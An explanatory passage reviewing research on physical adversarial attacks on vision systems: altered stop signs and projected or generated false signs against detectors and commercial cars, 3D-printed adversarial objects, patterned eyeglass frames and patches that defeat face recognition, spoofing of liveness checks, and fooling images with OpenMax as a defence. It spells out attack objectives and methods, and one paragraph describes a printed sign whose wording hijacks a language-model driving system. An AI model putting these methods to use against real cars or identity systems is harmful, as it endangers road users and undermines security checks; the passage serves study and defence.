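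The attack on the detector lost most of its effect when the camera moved back by a metre, but the attack on the classifier worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues explain that the classifier attack used a coarser pattern, which was easier to see from a distance. Both results fit their claim that each perturbation works best at a particular distance, but they don't show that moving back always helps the network.

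The samples were small. At 1.5 metres, the detector found only 28 of 100 unaltered prints, so an attack had few signs to hide. The classifier recognised only nine of its 30 unaltered prints at that distance, so its 22% destruction rate is based on very few signs.

The group also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. The detector rarely mistook an altered sign for anything else. In one run, it mislabelled the sign in only two frames, both times as a sports ball, and the researchers attributed both errors to ordinary detector error. They admitted that they had tested the effect of angle only in a simple way and that their method of attacking the detector was not ideal.

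None of these attacks was designed to work from more than one viewpoint. The experiment therefore showed that existing perturbations were fragile, as the abstract says, but gave no strong reason to think better ones were impossible. Lu and colleagues wrote that the subject might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could make adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions.

### Objects designed for many viewpoints

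Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the question by including the changes of view in the attacker's calculation. Earlier methods looked for a change that fools the network on one exact image. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for a change that does so on average over many possible views:

maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

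x is the original image or surface pattern, x′ is the altered version, and t is a transformation picked at random, such as a rotation or a change in lighting. E is the average over these transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label. The second penalises visible changes, measured in LAB, a colour scale on which distances roughly match the differences people see. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

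At each step, the program picks a batch of random views and finds the change that improves the average result across them. A change that helps from one angle but hurts from others makes little difference to the average, so the search favours patterns that work across the range. This resembles the search for a universal perturbation, except that it uses many views of one object instead of many different photographs. In preliminary tests, however, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were not naturally robust to changes of view.

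In a test on flat images, researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures so that each would be given a random target label, then tested each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time. It labelled the altered pictures correctly 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the unaltered pictures under the same kinds of transformation.

A solid object is harder because turning it changes which parts of its surface are visible. The team used a 3D renderer, software that draws an object from any angle. For a given view, each pixel in the drawing is a weighted sum of values in the surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient can pass from the drawing back to the pattern. In tests on ten computer models of objects, each with 20 random target labels, the network gave the target label in 83.4% of views.

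The team then used commercial 3D printing to make a turtle and a baseball that the network was meant to classify as a rifle and an espresso, respectively. They also allowed for camera noise, changes in light and the printer's inaccurate colours. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving the camera up and down.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
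|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it didn't classify the altered turtle as a rifle, it often gave a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster".

These results show that changing the angle does not always defeat an attack. They are weaker evidence about distance, on which Lu's group had based most of its argument. In the simulation for the printed objects, the longest camera distance was only 20% greater than the shortest, whereas a sign looks five times as wide from a car 10 metres away as from one 50 metres away. The test also used a classifier, which did not have to locate the turtle in a cluttered scene. Making an attack work over a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of the team's changes were noticeable, though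 people could still recognise the object.

### From cropped signs to detectors

Road signs became the usual test of physical attacks. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues, a team from four American universities, altered stop signs so that a network read them as speed-limit signs, in one test using only four rectangular stickers. According to Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017), the misreadings persisted at different distances and angles. But the team had trained the network themselves and wrote that the attack would probably not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars.

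Lu's group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The sticker study had cropped each picture to the sign before classifying it. Lu's group tested the altered signs on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and neither was fooled. The group argued that a detector is harder to attack because it places its own box around the sign, and small errors in the box shift and rescale the pattern. They wrote that there was no evidence of patterns that could withstand all these changes.

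Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) produced such evidence themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they made physical signs that misled both detectors, though only with large perturbations. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, but a person would probably notice the changes and still see a stop sign. Both attacks worked on detectors, but without the near-invisible changes that had made the earlier work so striking.

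If people can see the change, an attacker might as well use a simpler method. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering a stop sign with a bag, or knocking it over, takes less effort and expertise than computing stickers that make a network misread it. Cars already have to cope with signs that have blown down, so their designers can't rely on detecting every sign.

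The objection that an attacker could simply knock down a sign applies best to attacks that hide one. An attacker can also make a car detect a sign where none exists, which knocking one down can't do. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes both kinds of attack, including inconspicuous stickers that a detector mistakes for a stop sign. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers altered harmless signs and logos so that a recognition system read them as traffic signs. A person looking for the cause might see only an advertisement.

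### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had trained or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. The researchers had no access to the system's weights. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes another experiment, in which road markings made Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane into oncoming traffic.

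These demonstrations show that an attack can work on a particular car, but not how many cars are vulnerable. In March 2025, UC Irvine (2025) announced what its researchers called the first large-scale test of sign recognition in top-selling consumer car brands, using three representative types of attack. The university warned that such attacks could cause speeding or unintended emergency braking, and mentioned Waymo's 150,000 driverless rides a week. But overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than earlier research had led the team to expect, and tests on consumer cars provide little evidence about Waymo's system.

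The team suggested that one major reason was a design they called spatial memorisation, which is common in commercial systems. A car with this design stores the location of each sign it detects, so the sign stays on its display even if the car fails to detect it in a later frame. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack hides a sign in 95% of frames and the car takes 20 independent frames as it approaches. The chance that the car never detects the sign is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the car relied on the majority of frames, as Lu's group had proposed, the attack would almost always succeed.

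The same memory could make false signs more dangerous. If a false sign fools the car in 5% of frames, the chance of at least one detection in 20 frames is about 64%. Real frames aren't independent and a real system may require several detections, but inventing a sign would still require fooling fewer frames than hiding one.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of false signs on two commercial cars. The researchers used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble street art or advertisements but that a detector classifies as a particular sign. They drove each car past a picture ten times in each scenario, with the picture either ahead of the car or to the side. In 97% of the runs, the display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. Between runs, the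 researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one detection couldn't count twice.

The test took place on one sunny afternoon and counted only whether a symbol appeared on the display, so it doesn't show that either car would have braked. In a simulator, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Pictures made with three earlier methods never made it stop, which Ma and colleagues attribute mainly to the pictures' short range.

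The pictures also fooled other detectors more often than an older kind made by adjusting individual pixels did. In simulation, the older kind fooled the detector used to create it 98.6% of the time, but fooled seven others between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time. The new pictures fooled all eight at least 42% of the time. When 121 people looked at such images, 21% thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought the new pictures were likely to appear in daily life. Many of the pictures might therefore still look odd beside a road.

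### Newer attacks, and how far the tests reach

Many physical tests still take place at short range. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers photographed signs printed on A4 paper, as Lu's group had done eight years earlier. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used a real "Speed Limit 35" sign with two paper bars covering about 19% of it. Four ordinary networks identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs, and versions trained to be more robust identified it in 12. The camera was at most 4.58 metres from the sign, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

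Signs are also hard to protect by covering a suspected patch, because the cover may hide the sign's digits or symbol. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that an existing method of this kind could guarantee the right answer for at most 4.8% of test images. Training the network on covered signs raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

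Some attacks need no visible change to the sign. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light, which cameras can record but people can't see. They report high success rates on two signs and 12 models, at distances up to 20 metres. Unlike a sticker, the light can be switched on remotely when a particular car approaches. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also covers attacks that use shadows, headlights and patches that reflect light at night.

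*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that depends on the movement that Lu's group had expected to protect cars. A fixed pattern on a vehicle changes in appearance as another car moves relative to it. The second car's vision system makes a slightly different error in locating the vehicle from each angle. Together, these errors make the vehicle appear to cut in, so the second car brakes.

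Success in simulation doesn't fully carry over to real objects. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 model car fooled three families of vision model in 66% to 73% of cases. The success rates were higher in simulation, and the paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make a system misjudge how far away an obstacle is. Stereo systems estimate distance by matching points between the views of two cameras, and repeated stripes contain many similar points that could match. A car could therefore label the obstacle correctly and still brake too late.

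Cars that use language models may also treat words in view as instructions. In an attack called CHAI, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz chose a sign's wording and colours to make such a system follow it. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on the driving model DriveLM. People can easily read the sign, but small visual details affect whether the model follows it. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that DriveLM didn't follow the word "Proceed" in black on neon green but did follow it in yellow on a darker green, even with pedestrians on the crossing. The researchers used simulations and a miniature robotic car, so the success rate doesn't apply to cars now on the road.

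## Eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested whether markings on a face could mislead a recognition system. They put computed patterns on the front of eyeglass frames and wore the frames in front of a camera.

Misleading software with something worn on the face poses two problems that a printed page doesn't. The wearer moves, so the camera never records quite the same pixels twice, and other people can see the wearer. Heavy make-up or a mask might mislead the software, but a guard would notice. Glasses are ordinary, and a wearer whom the system misidentifies can plausibly blame the software.

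The researchers studied dodging attacks, in which the system identifies the wearer as anyone else, and impersonation attacks, in which it has to identify the wearer as one particular other person. Impersonation should be harder because it is a targeted attack, while dodging is untargeted. Sharif's group pointed out that dodging could also appeal to people who have no criminal purpose but want to avoid surveillance.

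### What the computation has to achieve

Sharif's group attacked three networks and knew the weights of all of them. Each network was a classifier that chose from a fixed list of people. Other researchers had trained the first on about 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities, and it scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Sharif's group weren't on its list, so it would have misidentified them even without the frames. They therefore reused most of its layers in two new networks. One recognised ten people, including five from the laboratory, and the other recognised 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. With about 40 training pictures per person, the two networks identified 97.43% and 96.75% of test images correctly.

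The two goals lead to two objectives:

dodging: find the r that maximises loss(x + r, y)

impersonation: find the r that minimises loss(x + r, t)

Here x is a photograph of the wearer, r is the change, y is the wearer and t is the target. The loss is a variant of cross-entropy, and the attacker follows its gradient in small steps.

When the researchers allowed changes to the whole face in a digital file, both attacks succeeded every time, changing each pixel by only 1.7 levels on average. Nobody could put such a pattern on a real face. Printing a pattern and scanning it again altered its pixels by 22.9 levels on average, more than 13 times as much as the attack did.

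An attacker using frames can change only about 6.5% of the image but can use any colour there, rather than changing every pixel by up to epsilon. The earlier example of a weighted sum with equal weights shows why this can work. Moving 6.5% of the inputs by 128 levels, half the range, shifts the score as much as moving every input by about 8 levels. A change of 128 levels is also much larger than the average printing error.

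For frames that someone would actually wear, Sharif and colleagues added several requirements to the objective. For impersonation, they looked for the r that solves

minimise Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), with the sum taken over every photograph x in a set X

The set X contains photographs of the wearer in slightly different poses, because a pattern computed for one photograph might fail when the wearer turned their head. Summing over the set favours a pattern that works on all the photographs. The program also shifted and tilted the frames a little at each step, because real glasses don't sit in exactly the same place every time. Athalye and colleagues later used the same idea on a larger scale for their printed turtle.

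TV stands for total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

If a pixel has a value of 100 and its two neighbours have values of 103 and 104, the pixel adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the total. With neighbours of 130 and 140, it would add 50. A camera would record such sharp differences poorly, and smooth patches of colour also look more like something a person might choose to wear.

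The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours the printer can't produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and every printable colour, so an exact match scores zero. If a printer could produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.8 would score 0.6 × 0 = 0, while a white pixel (1) would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability count relative to fooling the network. The objective for dodging has the same extra terms.

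The frames start out in a single colour, and the gradient determines how the colours change. The target's appearance affects the pattern only through what the network learned in training. The computation doesn't copy anything from a picture of the target, although *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2016) described the glasses as "printed with elements of other people's faces".

### Results on files and on real faces

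The researchers first added the frames to photographs digitally. Dodging succeeded every time on all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time on the two smaller networks and in 91.67% of attempts on the one trained to recognise 2,622 people. Sharif's group suggested that with so many people to tell apart, images partway between the attacker and the target may be classified as other people, so the attack has to cross several decision boundaries.

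Sharif, Bhagavatula and their colleague Lujo Bauer then wore printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. Both networks recognised them in every photograph taken without frames. The last column of the table counts an impersonation only if the target's probability exceeded an acceptance threshold of 0.85 for the ten-person network or 0.90 for the other.

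| People the network knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
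| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. All the photographs behind each figure show one person in one pair of frames during one session, so the table contains only six cases of dodging and six of impersonation. Dodging worked in all six. The success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. The researchers chose the targets at random, so an attacker who could pick an easy target might do better.

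The thresholds were realistic. At 0.85, the ten-person network accepted 92.31% of correct matches and no wrong ones in ordinary use. At 0.90, the larger network accepted 92.01% of correct matches and 0.4% of wrong ones. Eliminating those wrong matches would have cut correct acceptances to 41.42%, making the system unusable.

Sharif's group argued that a success rate of one in six might be enough against a door or device that allows unlimited attempts. If attempts were independent, five attempts at 16.13% would give a 58% chance of at least one success. But both of the impersonations with rates near one in six fell to zero once the threshold was applied, so the argument holds only for a system without one. Three of the other four impersonations still worked in at least 75% of photographs. A threshold offers no protection against dodging, because a wearer who wants to avoid identification also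 succeeds when the system finds no match.

Sharif had to wear larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to get his results on the ten-person network. When he wore frames of the normal size, the network recognised him in every photograph of the dodging session. He was the only person whose training pictures for that network showed glasses, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him. If so, this may also have helped Bhagavatula impersonate him.

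The study needed a comparison with ordinary glasses, but the three researchers wore no frames in the photographs without the attack. A later paper by the same group partly filled this gap. On similar networks, digitally added frames with no computed attack caused misidentification 7.81% of the time with ten people and 26.87% of the time with 143. Glasses alone can therefore cause some errors, though far fewer than the 80% to 100% for the attack.

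The researchers acknowledged that the test conditions were narrow. Someone walking past a street camera can't control the light or the distance, so the results apply best to settings such as access control inside a building. The researchers also hadn't asked anyone whether the glasses looked suspicious, although the attack was meant to go unnoticed.

### Face++ and a face detector

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose weights they didn't have. It let customers upload labelled pictures and trained a recognition system on them. Given a new picture, it returned the three most likely people, with a confidence score for each.

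The researchers started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, added each to a photograph of the attacker and sent the results to the service. A method called particle swarm optimisation then moved every colour pattern part of the way towards the best ones found so far, and repeated the process. To rank the patterns, the researchers used

rank of target × (score of the top person ÷ score of the target)

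If the target is in second place with a score of 30 and the top person has a score of 60, the result is 2 × 60/30 = 4. The lowest possible result is 1, when the target comes first. If the target wasn't among the three names, the search had no score for the target, so it first tried to impersonate somebody who was. This sometimes brought the real target into the top three.

The researchers tried four pairs of attacker and target, three times each, and every attempt succeeded. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, far below the service's free allowance of 50,000 a month, so only a very strict limit on queries could prevent such attacks.

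In the attack on Face++, the researchers added the glasses to image files and never printed or wore them. Face++ had trained the system under attack on the researchers' own pictures of ten people, and a target is much more likely to appear among the top three matches from ten people than from a database of thousands. Like Papernot's attacks on custom-trained digit readers, the experiment shows that an attacker can work without the weights, but it is weak evidence about the systems Face++'s customers use.

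In a final experiment, the researchers tried to stop the Viola-Jones detector from finding a face at all. This detector was very widely used at the time but isn't a deep network. It scans an image with a series of classifiers, each based on simple light and dark features, and rejects a region as soon as one classifier does, so an attacker has to fool only one of them. Each classifier makes yes-or-no comparisons, which have no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced them with smooth curves to calculate the attack.

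They hid 19 of 20 faces this way, but the average change of about 16 levels per pixel was noticeable. After adding accessories such as a wig, a winter hat or bright contact lenses, they hid all 20 with an average change of about 3 levels. These changes, too, existed only in digital files.

### Frames that look like real designs

The 2016 objective favoured smooth colours, but these don't necessarily make a pattern look like a pair of glasses from a shop, and no formula describes that look. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues replaced the smoothness formula with examples. They trained a network called a generator to produce frame patterns, while a second network learned to distinguish its output from 16,680 images based on real designs. Training pushed the generator towards patterns that the second network classified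 as real and that made a face recognition network give the wrong name.

The three wearers then moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, and the researchers ran the 2016 method under the same conditions. They also asked 301 people online to judge whether patterns were real designs or generated by an algorithm.

| Measure | 2016 method | Generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average success at dodging | 67% | 97% |
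| Average success at impersonation | 31% | 70% |
| Patterns for worn frames that people judged to be real | 34% | 45% |

The 2016 method did worse here than in the original study. Two likely reasons are the larger head movements and the group's training of the new networks on faces with added glasses, which was meant to reduce errors caused by ordinary frames. The average for dodging also combines very different results for different wearers. Against the four networks tested, the 2016 method succeeded in 0%, 0%, 0% and 36% of video frames for Sharif, who had also needed larger eyeglass frames in the original study, but in 82% to 100% for the other two wearers.

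The average impersonation rate for the generated frames leaves out some failures. If a target was too difficult, the researchers picked another at random, and they tried 22 targets to get the 12 results in the average. Success rates for those 12 ranged from 3% to 100%, and four fell to zero with an acceptance threshold.

People judged only 61% of the real designs to be real, so the generated patterns came closer to passing as real than the 45% suggests. The new patterns looked more natural to participants than the old ones, but participants saw only flat pictures of the frames alone, so the study can't show whether a guard would notice the patterns on someone's face.

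The group also varied the lighting from about as dim as a corridor to as bright as a shop. Dodging still worked 96% of the time and impersonation 61%, because the computation included a model of how light changes the frames' colours. Without this model, Sharif's success at dodging fell from 88% to 40%.

An attacker can sometimes use frames designed for other people. In digital tests, Sharif and colleagues used pictures of 100 people to design ten pairs, and over 90% of people whose pictures they hadn't used could dodge recognition with at least one of them. Such frames resemble a universal perturbation, but they cover only a small part of the image. When the group gave video stills of successful dodging to a network of a different design, the attack worked again in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the networks.

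They also tested a separate network trained to detect attacks. It made no mistakes on the 20 people in its initial test, but when they trained the generator to fool both this detector and the face recognition network, all the dodging attempts and at least 90% of the impersonations succeeded. These tests were digital, and the frames that evaded the detector looked less natural.

### Cameras that see in the dark

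Some face recognition systems light the face with near-infrared lamps around the camera, so they work in the dark and ordinary lighting affects them less. Researchers had reason to think these systems would be harder to attack, since an infrared picture has one channel instead of three and varies less. In 2023 Cohen and Sharif tested this idea on research models in *Accessorize in the Dark*. They cited Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello as widely used examples of such systems, but did not attack either product.

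These models identify an infrared picture by finding the most similar face in a gallery of ordinary photographs, so an attacker has to change similarities instead of softmax probabilities. For dodging, Cohen and Sharif looked for a pattern that made the picture less similar to the wearer's photograph and more similar to the photograph of whichever other person was closest at that moment.

For impersonation, the researchers wanted the target's similarity score to be at least 0.2 higher than anyone else's, on a scale where 1 means identical. If the target scored 0.6, anyone scoring above 0.4 added a penalty. The margin allows for losses when the printed frames differ from the digital design. As in 2016, the objective also included smoothness, printability and small shifts of the frames, but the pattern was grey because the camera records no colour.

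Three people wore the printed frames in one dark room, and the researchers took ten photographs for each attack. Across six models, dodging succeeded in 98.33% of photographs on average and impersonation in 77.77%. The researchers didn't apply an acceptance threshold, and the 2016 results suggest that impersonation would succeed less often with one.

One of the six models had extra training on faces partly covered by a computed rectangular patch. This did almost nothing against dodging, which still succeeded in 96.66% of photographs. Impersonation success fell to an average of 36.66%, with one wearer succeeding in all ten photographs, another in one and the third in none. Three pairs of people are too few to show how much the training helped.

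Glasses made to fool one model worked unevenly on others. Five of the six models were forms of a network called LightCNN. One was the original, and the other four, including the one with extra training, were trained or tested in different ways on infrared faces. When the researchers tested glasses made for one of three main versions on the other two, dodging succeeded in 23% to 63% of photographs. On ResNeSt, a network of a different design, dodging with the same glasses succeeded in at most 13% of photographs, and impersonation never succeeded.

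Cohen and Sharif also tried other accessories in digital tests. On one model, impersonation succeeded 58.43% of the time with stickers, compared with about 91% with glasses. Patterns on face masks tended to contain odd facial features that would attract attention. As an immediate defence, the researchers suggested having a person check that nobody is wearing a facial accessory, but this is expensive and would inconvenience people who need glasses.

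### Copies of a face and checks for a live person

The glasses make a system misidentify the person wearing them. In spoofing, an attacker instead shows the system a copy of the rightful user's face, such as a photograph, video or mask. The recognition network may correctly match the copy to that user, but the system wrongly accepts it as a living person. Liveness checks try to prevent this by looking for signs such as natural movement and depth.

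In August 2016, two months before the glasses study, Xu, Price and colleagues (2016) showed in *Virtual U* how to get past liveness checks. They used a handful of a person's photographs from social media to build a three-dimensional model of the face, which could smile or raise an eyebrow. They displayed it on a virtual reality device. As the device moved, the picture changed as a solid head would, so a camera pointed at the screen recorded the movement and apparent depth of a real face. The method defeated several face authentication systems, including some with liveness checks.

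Sharif's group wrote that liveness checks could largely stop attacks with masks and downloaded photographs. Xu and colleagues' work weakens that claim for systems that rely only on an ordinary colour camera and movement. Xu's group argued that such systems need another source of information that the attacker can't imitate on a screen.

Spoofing and adversarial examples need different defences. Nothing obvious would make a liveness check reject someone in patterned glasses, because the wearer is alive and moves naturally. Making the recognition network resistant to computed patterns wouldn't stop a virtual head, and a more accurate network might even match the virtual head to the rightful user more reliably.

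Official terms don't always distinguish adversarial glasses from masks. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists both as tools for presentation attacks, a category defined in the standard ISO/IEC 30107. A product may therefore pass a presentation-attack test that used only photographs, videos and masks, and still be vulnerable to adversarial glasses.

### Attacks on newer systems

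The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces wearable attacks from the 2016 frames to later stickers, patches and masks. Some later methods model how a sticker bends on skin or how a camera distorts colour. Others are designed to produce patterns that work on several recognition models at once.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a symmetrical grey patch for the forehead. Its designers built the pattern step by step from a model's responses, without using the model's weights. In most of their example video frames, the model scored the wearer as more similar to unrelated people than to themselves. The patch also misled a second model. This suggests that dodging still works on a recent system, but people would notice a forehead patch much more easily than a pair of glasses.

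*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that an earlier method, AT3D, produces textured shapes that an attacker can 3D-print and wear on the face to evade both recognition and anti-spoofing defences. Another method projects a computed mask onto the face with light. The paper also notes that recent physical attacks often need special equipment, manufacturing or a separate design for each person, which makes them harder to use than a pair of paper-covered frames.

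In October 2026, *Ghost Attack* introduced a method based on Pepper's ghost, a theatrical illusion in which a reflection appears to share the stage with the actors. The attack places the illusion between the face and the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to wear anything or tamper with the camera. The resulting picture has to pass as an acceptable face, match another person and get past two further checks, one for spoofing and one for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces.

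The researchers built the device from consumer electronics and recorded 100 identities. They report that the illusion could evade recognition and both checks at once, with a high success rate against five open-source recognition models, though the rate varied between them. Success on open-source models doesn't show that a commercial system would accept the same illusion.

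## Confident labels for meaningless images

A fooling image, unlike an altered stop sign or a face in patterned glasses, shows nothing that people would recognise, but a network labels it with high confidence. Several later studies used the images from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) as a test.

### Breeding images for a network

The researchers used two trained networks, AlexNet for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and LeNet for handwritten digits. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves images by trial and error. It keeps the best image for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the current best in any class for which the network gives it a higher probability. The search uses the network's probabilities but not its gradient.

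The results depended on how the program stored an image. In one version, it stored every pixel value as a separate number, started from random noise and changed the numbers independently, which produced images that looked like television static. In the other version, it stored a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so one change could alter the whole picture and produce symmetry or repeated shapes. Visitors to a website had already used such formulas to breed pictures of recognisable objects. Nguyen's group hoped that evolution would do the same, but most of the results were abstract patterns.

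The group also used gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added, and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. A targeted attack uses the same kind of calculation, but has to keep the image close to a particular photograph.

| Network | How the group made the images | Median probability of the label |
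|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Evolution, either version, 200 generations | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Evolution, separate pixels, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Evolution, patterns, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| AlexNet | Gradient ascent | 99.99% (where the search stopped) |

On ordinary validation photographs, AlexNet's median probability was 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. The network gave the evolved patterns about as much confidence as photographs it labelled correctly. Static was much less successful, reaching 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

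Many of the patterns contain some features of the object named in the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. People wouldn't guess these labels, but can often see the reason once they know them. The evolutionary algorithm only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, not the whole object. Many patterns repeat the same feature, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn parts and textures more than overall structure.

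Some of the images also fooled a second network. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. When the search used the average probability from three networks, it still reached at least 90% for 231 classes.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

An obvious remedy is to retrain the network with an added class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues did this using the evolved patterns, then evolved new images to try to fool the retrained network.

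They repeated the cycle for digits until they had fifteen networks. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the fifteenth network's training set. The median probability for new fooling images ranged from 72.5% to almost 100% across the networks, with no lasting decline, and was 99.15% for the last.

On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the network's median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The group suspected that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. To check what the network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on the website, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had evidently learned the general style of these patterns, so the drop in confidence is weak evidence that it would resist fooling images made another way, such as by gradient ascent.

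### How softmax produces near-certainty

The toy network whose only labels are "washer", "dishwasher" and "hamster" gave a washing machine scores of 5, 3 and 1, and so a probability of 86.7% for "washer". A picture of coloured stripes might get −3, −9 and −10. All three scores are much lower, but their exponentials are 0.0498, 0.00012 and 0.00005, and the first makes up 99.7% of the total. The network would therefore label the stripes "washer" with more confidence than it did the washing machine.

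This happens because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged. The gap between first and second place is 6 for the stripes and 2 for the washing machine. The gap can widen when an image looks less like a dishwasher, even if it looks no more like a washing machine.

The 99.7% is the chance that the picture shows a washer, assuming it shows one of the three known objects. The overall chance of a washer also depends on how likely the picture is to show any of the three. If that likelihood is one in a thousand for a picture of stripes, the chance of a washer is 0.997 × 0.001, or about 0.1%. Softmax doesn't estimate whether the picture shows any of the known objects, so a high probability isn't evidence that the object is there.

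AlexNet learns p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. Nguyen's group suggested that a generative model, which also learns how likely the image itself is, p(X), could discount a confident label on an image unlike anything in its training data. The group couldn't test this because the generative models of the time didn't work well on images as large as ImageNet's.

They also pointed out that a network divides the whole space of possible images among its labels, although its training photographs occupy only a small part of that space. The region for "starfish" therefore extends far beyond pictures of starfish. If the scores change in roughly straight lines, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, the starfish score rises further above the others as an image moves deeper into that region, and the probability the network gives to "starfish" approaches 100%.

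### OpenMax and the option of answering "unknown"

A simple safeguard is to reject any answer below some probability, but fooling images get past it because the network gives its answers for them high probabilities. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), presented at a conference in 2016, proposed replacing softmax with a layer called OpenMax, which can also answer "unknown".

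OpenMax uses the pattern of all 1,000 scores. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish. A fooling image for "hammerhead" raises that score, but the related scores usually don't match those of a real photograph. For each class, Bendale and Boult averaged the score patterns of the training images that the network had labelled correctly. They then measured how far each image's pattern was from the average and fitted a statistical curve to the 20 largest distances. The curve converts a new image's distance from the average into a probability that the image doesn't belong to the class.

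For a new image, OpenMax reduces the scores of the ten highest-scoring classes according to how badly the image fits each one. It assigns the total amount removed to an extra class, "unknown", and applies the softmax formula to all 1,001 scores. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

If another striped picture gets scores of 5, 1 and 0 from the toy network, softmax gives "washer" 97.6%. If the pattern is far from the average for washers, OpenMax might move 80% of the "washer" score, or 4 of its 5 points, to "unknown". This example leaves the other two scores unchanged for simplicity, so "unknown" gets 89.5% and "washer" gets 4.5%.

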